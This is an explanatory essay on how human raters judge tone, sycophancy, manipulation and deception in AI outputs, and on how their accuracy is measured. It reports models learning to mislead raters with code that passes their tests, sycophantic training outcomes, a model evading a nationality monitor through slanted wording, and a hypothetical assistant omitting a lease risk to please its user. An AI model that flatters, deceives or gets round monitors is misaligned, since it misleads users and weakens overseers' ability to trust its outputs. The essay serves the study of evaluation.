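# What expertise human raters need to judge tone, intent and subtle deception in AI outputs

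## How people rate AI outputs and how their accuracy is measured

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people called raters to score, label or compare the models' outputs. Some of this work involves checking facts, such as whether a program runs or a date is right. Some is closer to judging a person, such as deciding whether a reply is kind or condescending, flatters the user, plays on the user's fears to win a point, or leaves a false impression even though every sentence in it looks sound.

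Researchers have separate names for these faults. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Manipulation is influencing people by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning or emotions instead of giving them reasons. Deception is creating a false belief to achieve some goal, so a mistake alone does not count. A subtle falsehood is a false or misleading claim that looks correct on an ordinary reading, whatever its cause.

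In a scoring task, the rater gives a single output a number. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in *I Work in Hollywood*, recalls reading chatbot conversations in which users asked whether their feelings were justified and whether they were lovable, then grading the chatbot from 1 to 5 and justifying the grade in writing. In a labelling task, the rater puts an output in a category, such as "hateful" or "deceptive". In a comparison task, the rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a contract worker on Google's Gemini models described working from a prompt and two sample responses. Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

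### From ratings to rewards

Ratings matter because developers train models on them. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first collects ratings, often comparisons, on a large set of outputs. Asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce more outputs that the reward model scores highly.

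Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that are easy to confuse in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): what the developer wants, such as a correct answer; what human raters approve, usually while working alone and under time pressure; and the reward model's imitation of that approval. Training uses only this imitation, which reproduces the raters' mistakes.

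The mathematics shows how a small weakness can grow. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into rewards, each answer receives a number *r* such that

P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal rewards for two answers correspond to an even split among raters, and a reward gap of about 0.41 corresponds to a 60–40 split. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse what happens when a developer trains a model using such rewards. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high reward.

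In a hypothetical case, a user states a false belief, and the model has two possible replies, one that agrees and one that corrects, each equally likely before training. Six raters in ten prefer the reply that agrees. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 5 it agrees 88% of the time, and with β at 10, 98%, so a mild preference among the raters becomes nearly constant behaviour in the model. Real models choose among more than two replies, and real training only approximates the formula, but in their computational experiments Shapira and colleagues found that gaps of this kind were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they examined. The effect is smaller when the model was already nearly certain to correct the user, because training then has little agreement to amplify.

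A reward model learns the overall bias of its raters. If one rater favors agreement and another dislikes it just as much, their comparisons cancel out and the model learns no preference either way. But a blind spot that most raters share will remain even if more raters of the same kind are hired. Flattery seems to be such a case. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

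Raters can also miss errors for mundane reasons. Before training a model to write programs, Wen and colleagues watched how their raters, students of computer science or electronic engineering, checked code. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore imitated this habit by rewarding the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests available. After training, raters approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while the share of correct programs barely rose. The raters' error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7%. Although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, the model had learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the tests the raters thought to run.

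For code, a developer can run a fuller set of tests and reward the model for passing them. Tone and good faith have no equivalent test, so a model's training on these qualities is limited by how well people judge them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things its reward signals are meant to capture. It also describes how thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users probably contributed to the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025.

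### Who the raters are

A generalist rater, such as a former shop assistant who compares two replies to a question about a family quarrel, has no special training for the judgement at hand. A crowd worker is a generalist whom a developer or researcher recruits through an online platform. A domain expert knows the subject matter of the output, like a physician who checks a chatbot's advice on doses. An interpretive expert, such as a communication researcher, psychologist, linguist or rhetorician, is trained to analyse language or conduct. A linguist might notice that a model's apology leaves out what the apology is for.

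Whether a rater is a domain expert or a generalist depends on the task. A physician is a domain expert when rating doses but a generalist when rating whether the advice sounds cold, unless their medical training also covered tone.

Developers use a mixture of raters and disclose little about it. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed about 1,400 raters on Google's AI products. Its "generalist raters" started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually held a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. One of the first 25 super raters had spent almost a decade working in elementary schools. A scheme like this pays for education in general, but a doctorate in history does not make a rater an expert on tax questions. A union organiser quoted in the article estimated that Google might rely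 on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

Demand has also moved towards subject knowledge. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed 500 of the people training its Grok chatbot, telling them that it no longer needed most "generalist AI tutor positions". It planned to expand tenfold its team of specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the recruitment platform Mercor was placing tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic still uses crowd workers as well, engaging them through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according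 to its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026).

Little is publicly known about how such workers qualify or what instructions they follow. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades developers on what they disclose. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company no credit for disclosing its main sources of human-generated data or the instructions it gives the people who produce that data. Anthropic told CRFM that the data came from internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary.

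Evidence that developers recruit experts in interpretation for that skill is harder to find. Fowler, a professional writer of dialogue who graded emotional conversations, is perhaps the nearest case. But she graded them against what she calls a "bible", a document that prescribed how the assistant should respond, so it is unclear how much the job drew on her own skill with dialogue. According to the extract in Longreads (2026), the work was also unstable, with four platforms hiring and dropping her on seven projects between February and April 2026. OpenAI describes its in-house testers as experienced model designers who have absorbed the company's written specification of how its models should behave.

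### Agreement and accuracy

To compare kinds of raters, a researcher needs a measure of how good their judgements are. The obvious one is accuracy, the share of judgements that are right. Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, which is whatever the researcher checks the judgements against. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy, a target that presupposes such a standard. A full set of tests might be the standard for a program, but it is much less obvious what the standard would be for a condescending tone.

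Where they have no key, researchers often report inter-rater agreement instead: how far raters give the same scores beyond what chance would produce. The correction for chance is important. If two raters each call 80% of answers honest, they will agree on most answers even if both are guessing. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

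It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows its value for three invented batches of 100 answers, all labelled by the same two raters. Each rater chose "deceptive" in half of their disagreements.

| Batch | Both say "deceptive" | Both say "honest" | Raters split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
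| 2 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% | 68% | 1.00 |

Batches 1 and 2 have the same observed agreement, but kappa is lower in batch 2 because the raters would agree more often by chance. Each rater in that batch says "honest" 80 times in 100, so they would agree on 68% of the answers by chance (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers tend to use it when they have more than two raters, when some ratings are missing, or when the scale has an order, so that a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

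Batch 3 shows that neither statistic can detect errors the raters share. Suppose an investigation later establishes that 40 of those 100 answers were deceptive, and that both raters passed the same 20 of them. Kappa would still be 1.00, even though the raters missed half of the deceptive answers. The programming study by Wen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Its raters' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 but with the actual correctness of the programs at only 0.49, as one would expect of people who run the same few simple tests. High agreement is good evidence that raters are applying the same standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

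### Discrimination and response bias

Even with a sound reference standard, the number of deceptive answers a rater catches can mislead on its own, because it leaves out the honest answers the rater wrongly flags. Suppose two raters each read 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers. Rater A flags 80 of the deceptive answers and 40 of the honest ones, while Rater B flags 60 of the deceptive answers and 20 of the honest ones.

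Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements of this kind, separates two things that the raw count mixes together. Discrimination is the ability to tell deceptive items from honest ones, whatever the rater's general level of suspicion. Response bias is a general tendency to answer "honest" or "deceptive"; when the tendency is towards "honest", researchers call it truth bias. The usual measure of discrimination is d-prime:

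d-prime = z(share of deceptive items flagged) − z(share of honest items flagged).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones become negative. A rater who flags honest and deceptive items at the same rate has a d-prime of 0.

For Rater A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a d-prime of about 1.10. For Rater B, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, and the difference is again about 1.10. A is more suspicious than B and no more discerning. A rater who flagged 80 of the deceptive answers and only 20 of the honest ones would have a d-prime of about 1.68, and that would be a real gain in skill. (The calculation assumes that the impressions honest and deceptive answers make on a rater both follow normal curves of the same width. This is a convenient simplification, and real judgements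 may depart from it.)

A and B also have the same accuracy in this test, 70%, but only because half of the answers were deceptive. Suppose they rate 1,000 answers, of which 50 are deceptive, and flag deceptive and honest answers at the same rates as before. A catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 380 honest answers, for an accuracy of 61%. B catches 30 and wrongly flags 190, for an accuracy of 79%. A third person who rated every answer honest would be 95% accurate and catch no deception. Which rater a developer should prefer depends on how bad a missed deception is compared with a false alarm, which d-prime doesn't measure.

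After a course on the tricks of persuasion, people may flag more manipulative messages simply because they flag more messages of every kind. A study that reports only how many deceptive items its participants caught cannot rule this out, so it cannot show that the course made them better at recognizing deception.

There is little direct evidence on whether training in interpretation, psychology or rhetoric makes people more discerning judges of AI outputs than domain experts or generalists, or mainly changes how suspicious they are. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked in 2019 who makes a good judge of arguments between AI systems, but few studies give the same AI outputs to different kinds of rater and check their verdicts on deception against a reference standard. Much of what researchers know about detecting lies and manipulation comes from people judging other people's speech and writing,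 whereas a model has no face or voice to read and may have no intention behind its words in the ordinary sense.

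## What makes a judgement of tone, intent or deception correct

To compare kinds of rater, a researcher first has to decide which verdicts are right, and that is hard. Suppose a user asks an assistant to comment on her plan for a café that will earn most of its money from evening cocktails. She attaches the lease she is about to sign, and a clause on its ninth page forbids the sale of alcohol. The assistant replies that the menu is original, the prices are realistic and her enthusiasm comes through on every page. All of that is true, but the reply doesn't mention the clause.

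### Telling the faults apart

Tone is the attitude towards the reader that the wording conveys. Here it is warm, which a rater can tell from the words alone. The warmth is not a fault, since the assistant could have been just as warm and still pointed to page nine.

Intent is the goal behind the choice of words, and nothing in the reply reveals it. The assistant could have written the same reply whether it missed the clause or found it and left it out to keep the user happy.

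The reply is sycophantic if praise replaced a warning that the user needed but would not have liked. One way to check is to submit the same plan as a rival's work. If the assistant now mentions the clause, the user's feelings about her plan probably made the difference. Definitions of sycophancy vary. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several, including a preference for the user's beliefs over the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes it as the failure of a boundary between getting on with the user and keeping to the facts.

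Praise is not necessarily manipulation, but it would become so if the assistant used it to get round the user's judgement, for instance by adding that someone with her courage need not bother with small print. Inventing a rival bidder to hurry her into signing would also be manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Under the definitions used here, the two overlap, but either can occur without the other. An assistant can manipulate a user by playing on her fears with true facts, or deceive her with a false figure that exploits no weakness.

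The reply is deceptive if it leaves the user believing that the café can open as planned and if that false belief serves some goal, such as a high rating for the assistant. If the assistant just overlooked page nine, it made a mistake. Philosophers dispute both parts of this definition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews their work and reports that some hold that deception must be intentional, while others disagree. Some also count it as deception to let a person keep a false belief, as the reply does with the café owner.

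The reply contains no subtle falsehood, but suppose the assistant had added that the premises would suit a late bar. The location and floor plan make that claim look correct, and only someone who had read the lease closely would see the problem. The claim would be a subtle falsehood whether the assistant made it by mistake or deliberately.

### Four reference standards

The simplest standard is an outside fact. The lease shows that the plan cannot work and that no sentence in the reply is false, so a rater who checked each sentence and found no errors would be right. Researchers can build such facts into a test. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes five artificial environments, including one where a model gives self-serving investment advice and one where it can conceal facts from a car buyer. The set-up determines the label, so nobody has to judge the model's manner. In ordinary use,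 without such a set-up, somebody has to know that the lease clause matters.

Another option is a written framework, which defines the fault in advance for trained coders to apply. A rater's verdict is correct if it matches the coders' verdict. However, the result depends on the framework, so coders who do their job properly can still reach different verdicts on the same reply. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, counted the omission of material risks as concealment, a form of deception, so their coders would presumably mark the café reply as deceptive. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. Warm praise is not on the list, so their coders would find no manipulation in the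 reply.

Researchers can also measure the effect on the recipient. Abdulhai and colleagues simulated conversations, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and proposed a measure called belief misalignment, the gap between what the listener believes after each statement and what is true. An older measure, deceptive regret, records only how far the listener's beliefs move. Suppose the café owner starts out 90% sure that she may sell alcohol. The warm reply raises this to 95%, while an honest reply would have cut it to 5%. Deceptive regret is then 0.05 for the warm reply and 0.85 for the honest one, so it wrongly rates the honest reply as more deceptive. On this single fact, belief misalignment is 0.95 for the warm reply and 0.05 for the honest one.

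In Abdulhai and colleagues' tests, belief misalignment agreed with human ratings of deception more closely than the other measures, including a count of false statements. But the listeners were language models, so this is only indirect evidence about effects on people.

Akbulut and colleagues measured effects on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to a model that argued for one side of a question or read cards that favoured one side. In conversations about public policy, an AI judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of the model's responses when the researchers had told it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal. Yet in that domain the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, appeals to fear and guilt were associated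 with less change, and maligning others with more. A coder who correctly marks an appeal to fear may therefore be marking a message that didn't change the reader's beliefs or behaviour.

The last kind of evidence consists of facts about the model, such as the reasoning text it produces before answering or a log of the files it opened. If the log shows that the assistant never opened the lease, the omission was an error. If the assistant noted the clause in its reasoning text and proposed skipping it to avoid discouraging the user, the case for deception is strong. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software development, has a separate label for "hallucination or capability failure", so a model is not counted as hiding a problem it never noticed.

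Without logs, a researcher can ask the model a simpler version of the same question. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) classifies a wrong answer to a complex question as deceptive behaviour when the model answers the simple version correctly. But this measure alone cannot rule out that the complex question was too hard and the model was guessing.

The table applies the four standards to two versions of the café story. The assistant's reply is word for word the same in both.

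| Reference standard | Assistant overlooks the clause; user believes the reply and signs | Assistant notices the clause and leaves it out to please; user's solicitor has already warned her |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fact | No false sentence, though the plan cannot work | No false sentence, though the plan cannot work |
| Written framework that counts omitted risks | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Effect on the recipient | Misled | Not misled |
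| Facts about the model | Mistake | Deceptive |

A developer who wants fewer users to sign bad leases has reason to care most about how the model's outputs affect those users. If the worry is that a model might hide things from its overseers, the developer needs facts about the model, even when nobody has been fooled yet.

### Whether anyone can rate a model's intent

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing in the machine selects this combination because it misleads anyone, even though the output looks like a plan to deceive.

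Chance also affects a language model's output, because the software usually picks each word or word fragment at random, with higher-scored ones more likely. A model that strongly favours an honest continuation can therefore still produce a misleading one now and then. Even a steady preference for falsehood is not enough for Shkolnikov, who would compare falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that don't. In the café case, a researcher could add a clause to the lease that grants three months' free rent. If the assistant leaves out this good clause as often as the bad one, it just reads leases poorly. If it leaves out only the bad one, the expected effect on the user may be shaping its replies. Even then, the strategy might have come from its training data or its instructions, much as a person might read out a misleading script that somebody else wrote.

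Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Researchers need such examples to test tools for detecting strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something.

Judging deception is difficult partly because it is hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, reflex becomes the better explanation. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model that summarised loan applications was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model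 learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. A reader sensitive to tone might well notice the slant, but the summaries would not show whether the model planned to get past the monitor or had merely acquired a habit of harsher wording.

Role-play also makes deception hard to judge. In one item from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its ramrod posture and locked gaze, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

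Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it identified itself as Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. By contrast, it readily dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its answer was not a lie.

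Here, a system "believes" something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they usually know what it wants, such as food or safety. Raters of a language model are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. In a plain conversation, the model also takes no actions apart from its words, so raters cannot compare what it says with what it does.

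Smith and colleagues consider several ways to address the problem. Reasoning text is useful for current models, which tend to spell out complicated deceptive plans, but labels based on it will misclassify any unspoken deception as honest. Researchers can also train a known belief into a model, but they must then check that the belief took hold, using much the same methods as before. Smith and colleagues do not think the task is impossible. They recommend varying the model's circumstances and studying systems that take real actions, since what these systems do can differ from what they say.

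Such experiments take many runs, and even a well-trained rater with one transcript has only one. A rater who also has reasoning text or logs can make the narrower judgement of whether the record supports a claim about intent. Sycophancy may not require even that. Smith and colleagues expect that developers can measure and reduce it from behaviour alone, although Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word traditionally meant insincere flattery for personal gain, which presupposes a human motive.

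### Two ways of instructing annotators

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) told raters not to infer intent, but to call a response deceptive if it would leave the reader with a misleading impression, including through omission or one-sided presentation. They warned that being wrong or harmful does not by itself make an answer deceptive, and raters could answer "unclear". The raters were 22 students of computing, engineering and political science who first completed two tutorials. For each item, they saw the prompt, the model's final response and its reasoning text, which an ordinary user would not see.

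The same researchers gave an AI monitor a stricter rule. It had to identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form and what evidence suggested that this was deliberate. It also had to consider ten innocent explanations and not flag the response if the evidence was ambiguous. Excluding items that people found unclear, the human majority agreed with 94% of the monitor's "deceptive" labels but only 79% of its "non-deceptive" ones. This is roughly what we would expect if people were catching misleading impressions that had no visible plan behind them. The café reply, with no telltale reasoning text, would be an example.

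Agreement among AI judges was more uneven. Asad and colleagues gave four models the strict rule and the same 600 responses, and kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. They note that there is no true label to check the judges against.

For *DECOR*, Cai and colleagues used categories from research on human deception. Falsification means inventing facts or misattributing data, concealment means omitting material risks, and equivocation means using vague framing to mask a problem. Two specialists in language-model deception independently labelled 600 responses by the model DeepSeek-R1, spread evenly over five domains. Their agreement on whether a response was deceptive was very high in most domains:

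| Domain | Disagreements in 120 responses | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 4 | 0.93 |
| Healthcare | 5 | 0.91 |
| Social interaction | 7 | 0.88 |
| Entertainment | 7 | 0.87 |
| Education | 26 | 0.55 |

Cai and colleagues attribute the low figure for education to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from the simplification that teaching requires. A teacher who says that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets leaves out a lot, for good reason. To decide whether an omission is fair, a rater has to know what a good explanation at that level would include, and two specialists in deception may not know that.

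The high figures also have limits, because many of the scenarios push the model towards deceit. In one, it plays a publicist who must write a believable tweet about a celebrity's invented illness. Annotators can easily agree that such a tweet is false, but their agreement doesn't show whether the model deceived anyone strategically or just followed its instructions, which is the distinction Smith and colleagues care about.

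### The argument for interpretive experts

A developer might reason that people who study language and conduct for a living should judge whether a model is flattering or misleading its users. The argument needs four premises:

1. A defensible standard exists for these judgements.
2. Interpretive experts meet that standard more often than domain experts or generalists do.
3. Their advantage carries over from human speech and writing to AI text.
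4. The advantage survives when developers train models on the experts' ratings.

A premise might hold for tone and fail for lying, so the argument may be sound for some faults and not for others.

A critic who doubts that a defensible standard exists can point to the café reply, which passes or fails depending on the standard. Agreement between experts would not settle the matter, and even trained communication experts tend to agree less about a speaker's intentions than about other features of a message. A defender can answer that developers need only choose a standard that fits their purpose. If the purpose is to protect readers from false impressions, raters can ignore intent, as the students did.

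The main objection to the premise that interpretive experts do better is that the hard part is often knowing the fact the reply left out. A rhetorician may notice that the assistant praised everything except the legal position, but a property lawyer would check the lease first. An interpretive expert who flags the reply only because it gushes will also flag gushing replies to sound plans, and so won't be distinguishing deceptive replies from honest ones. Expertise could even be a handicap when the standard is the effect on the recipient, since an expert in persuasion is not a typical recipient.

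It is doubtful that skill with human language transfers to AI text, because much of that skill depends on motive. People who suspect a salesman of lying can ask what he stands to gain, but that question may have no good answer for a model. However, the automated auditor in *DECOR* uses a theory of human communication and works quite well. It splits the background material into single facts, weights them by importance and scores the response for each fact on the theory's four dimensions, which are omitting the fact, distorting it, changing the subject and obscuring the meaning. With GPT-4o as the auditor, a randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 93.5% of the time, against 89.9% when the researchers simply asked the same model whether the response was deceptive.

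But when Cai and colleagues kept the four dimensions and stopped splitting the material into facts, the figure fell to 89.1%, slightly below the result for the simple question. Much of the benefit seems to have come from checking fact by fact, which does not require a theory of deception. The test used AI auditors, so it is weak evidence of how well human experts would transfer their skill.

Even if interpretive experts begin with an advantage, training may gradually remove it. The model in the programming study by Wen and colleagues learned to pass its raters' checks. If experts mark down gushing praise, the assistant might likewise learn to adopt a measured, professional tone while leaving out the lease clause.

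Asad and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that delivery matters. They showed readers pairs of deceptive responses and asked which was more likely to influence their own thinking. Excluding ties, readers in 37 of 47 cases chose the response that the model had reported being more ready to defend. One response in each pair came from the original model and the other from a version trained on about 22,000 unethical choices, so the two responses may have differed in other ways too.

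The retrained version's deceptive answers were also more committed. In scenarios from one benchmark where both versions deceived without being instructed to, the share of answers with the two highest levels of commitment rose from 5% to 40%. The training examples contained no instructions to deceive, confidence ratings or expert judgements. The experiment therefore shows that training can make deceptive answers more committed as a side effect, but not whether those answers would deceive interpretive experts.

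## Judging tone: trained communication experts against crowd workers

Interpretive experts have a better chance of an advantage in judging tone than in any other judgement raters make about a model's outputs, because the evidence is in the words. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest comparison of experts and crowd workers on this kind of judgement. It studies empathic communication, which means responding to someone's feelings and experiences in a way that makes the person feel understood.

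People wrote all the supportive replies in that study, so it is evidence about human writing. There is some evidence from other work on whether its results also hold for AI outputs.

### How the comparison worked

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four collections, 200 in all. In each conversation, one side describes a personal problem and the other offers support. Empathetic Dialogues contains chats between crowd workers, and EPITOME contains posts and replies from mental-health forums on Reddit. In Perceived Empathy, strangers wrote replies to people who had recorded a difficult situation. In Lend an Ear, people offered support to a language model playing the role of someone with a problem.

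Each of the four collections has its own framework, a set of questions that raters answer on a scale. The 21 questions in total range from whether a reply was on topic to how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions.

The three experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They answered the questions independently. For three of the collections, the researchers reused crowd workers' ratings that earlier teams had gathered, and for Lend an Ear they recruited 150 new crowd workers. Between one and eleven crowd workers rated each conversation, and the researchers averaged their ratings. Three language models also rated every conversation, and the main results use one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

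The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa that counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between ratings of 2 and 5 counts nine times as much as one between 4 and 5.

Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini, and only 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's average. The paper's discussion gives this last figure as 0.20, but the median of the values in its results table is 0.33.

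The figure for Gemini doesn't mean that the model was a better judge than the experts, because the median of three ratings is steadier than any one person's rating and so easier to agree with. The model was also given written guidance drawn from communication research and three examples scored by experts. Even so, its kappa with the experts was just 0.17 on whether a supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, a fault that a developer would particularly want to catch.

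### Visible acts and inferred understanding

The experts agreed much more on some questions than on others, as this selection shows.

| Question, in short | Framework | Kappa between experts (median) | Kappa between experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much practical advice did the reply give? | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Did it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.51 |
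| Did the supporter shift the focus to themselves? | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Did the supporter encourage the person to say more? | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Did the reply express warmth or concern? | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Did the supporter dismiss the person's emotions? | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Did the supporter paraphrase to show understanding? | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Did the reply communicate an understanding? | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.37 |

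Agreement was high when the answer depended on something visible in the text, such as asking a question, giving advice or changing the subject to oneself. It was low on whether a reply showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues explain that a transcript doesn't reveal intentions, so questions about what the supporter meant or how the listener felt lead raters to guess.

This explanation doesn't fit every result. In the Perceived Empathy framework, raters had to estimate how far a reply would make the other person feel understood, validated or cared for. Those are inferences about somebody else's mind, yet the experts' median kappas on such questions were between 0.55 and 0.65. One reason may be that the experts formed a single overall impression of each reply and used it to answer several questions. Their answers to eight of the framework's nine questions overlapped so heavily that the researchers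 doubted whether the distinctions were useful.

The table suggests that developers writing instructions should ask raters what the assistant did. "Did the assistant ask what had happened?" will probably get more consistent answers than "Did the assistant understand?"

### Where the crowd went its own way

Crowd workers were more generous than the experts, giving higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In EPITOME, crowd workers found strong communication of understanding in half of the conversations, while the experts found it in a fifth.

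One supporter in Lend an Ear replied to a troubled partner with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissing the partner's emotions because it treats one person's bad experience as something that happens to everybody. Of the four crowd workers whose comments the researchers describe, one also saw a dismissal, but another called it validation, a third thought it encouraged the partner to say more, and the fourth saw a demonstration of understanding.

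In EPITOME, another supporter asked a lonely person, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" Everyone agreed this was a question about the person's situation. The crowd worker gave it the highest mark, but the experts considered it weak because it was superficial and left the work of support to the person who had asked for it.

In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts' median rating marked as dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding instead. No two experts differed in this way. The comparison is slightly unfair to the crowd because some conversations had many more crowd workers than experts, and a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter.

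Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters follow the rule that "it's the thought that counts" and give supporters credit for meaning well, whereas the experts score what the supporters wrote. The researchers add that when most people are asked to comfort someone, they write messages of only moderate quality by the standards of communication theory, so they may not notice when good support is missing. The crowd workers may also have put in less effort.

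The crowd workers could recognise warmth. When asked whether a reply expressed warmth, compassion or concern, they agreed with the experts' median rating at 0.70, which is higher than the experts' agreement with one another. They seem to have found it harder to tell whether a warm reply engaged with what the other person had said. If lay raters treat friendliness as a sign of listening, they would probably also overrate an assistant that praises a café plan without mentioning the lease. This prediction is extrapolated from human writing, and the 0.70 comes from a single collection whose raters had some training.

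### Why training and averaging did not close the gap

The eight EPITOME raters, hired by the original researchers through the freelancing platform Upwork, had received up to an hour of training, feedback on 100 ratings and spot checks. The experts found it easy to judge whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, but the raters' kappa with the experts on this question was only 0.51, against 0.76 between the experts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training of this kind does not solve the problem.

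In the results table, the trained raters did better than this conclusion implies. On the other two EPITOME questions, about warmth and about communicating an understanding, they agreed with the experts' median rating more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Some of that is because they were compared with a median rather than with individual experts. The study also had no untrained group rating the same replies, so it cannot show how much the hour of training helped.

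Averaging the crowd workers' ratings failed more clearly. A median of three crowd workers rated each Lend an Ear conversation, and on all six questions their average rating agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with one another. Averaging cannot remove a tendency to rate generously that most of the raters share.

Kappa can also be low just because one group rates more generously. Suppose experts rate four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and a crowd rates the same replies 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both groups put the replies in the same order, yet weighted kappa is only 0.38. This crowd has a response bias towards higher ratings, but it discriminates between good and bad replies as well as the experts do. A developer could correct the bias by subtracting two from each of the crowd's ratings.

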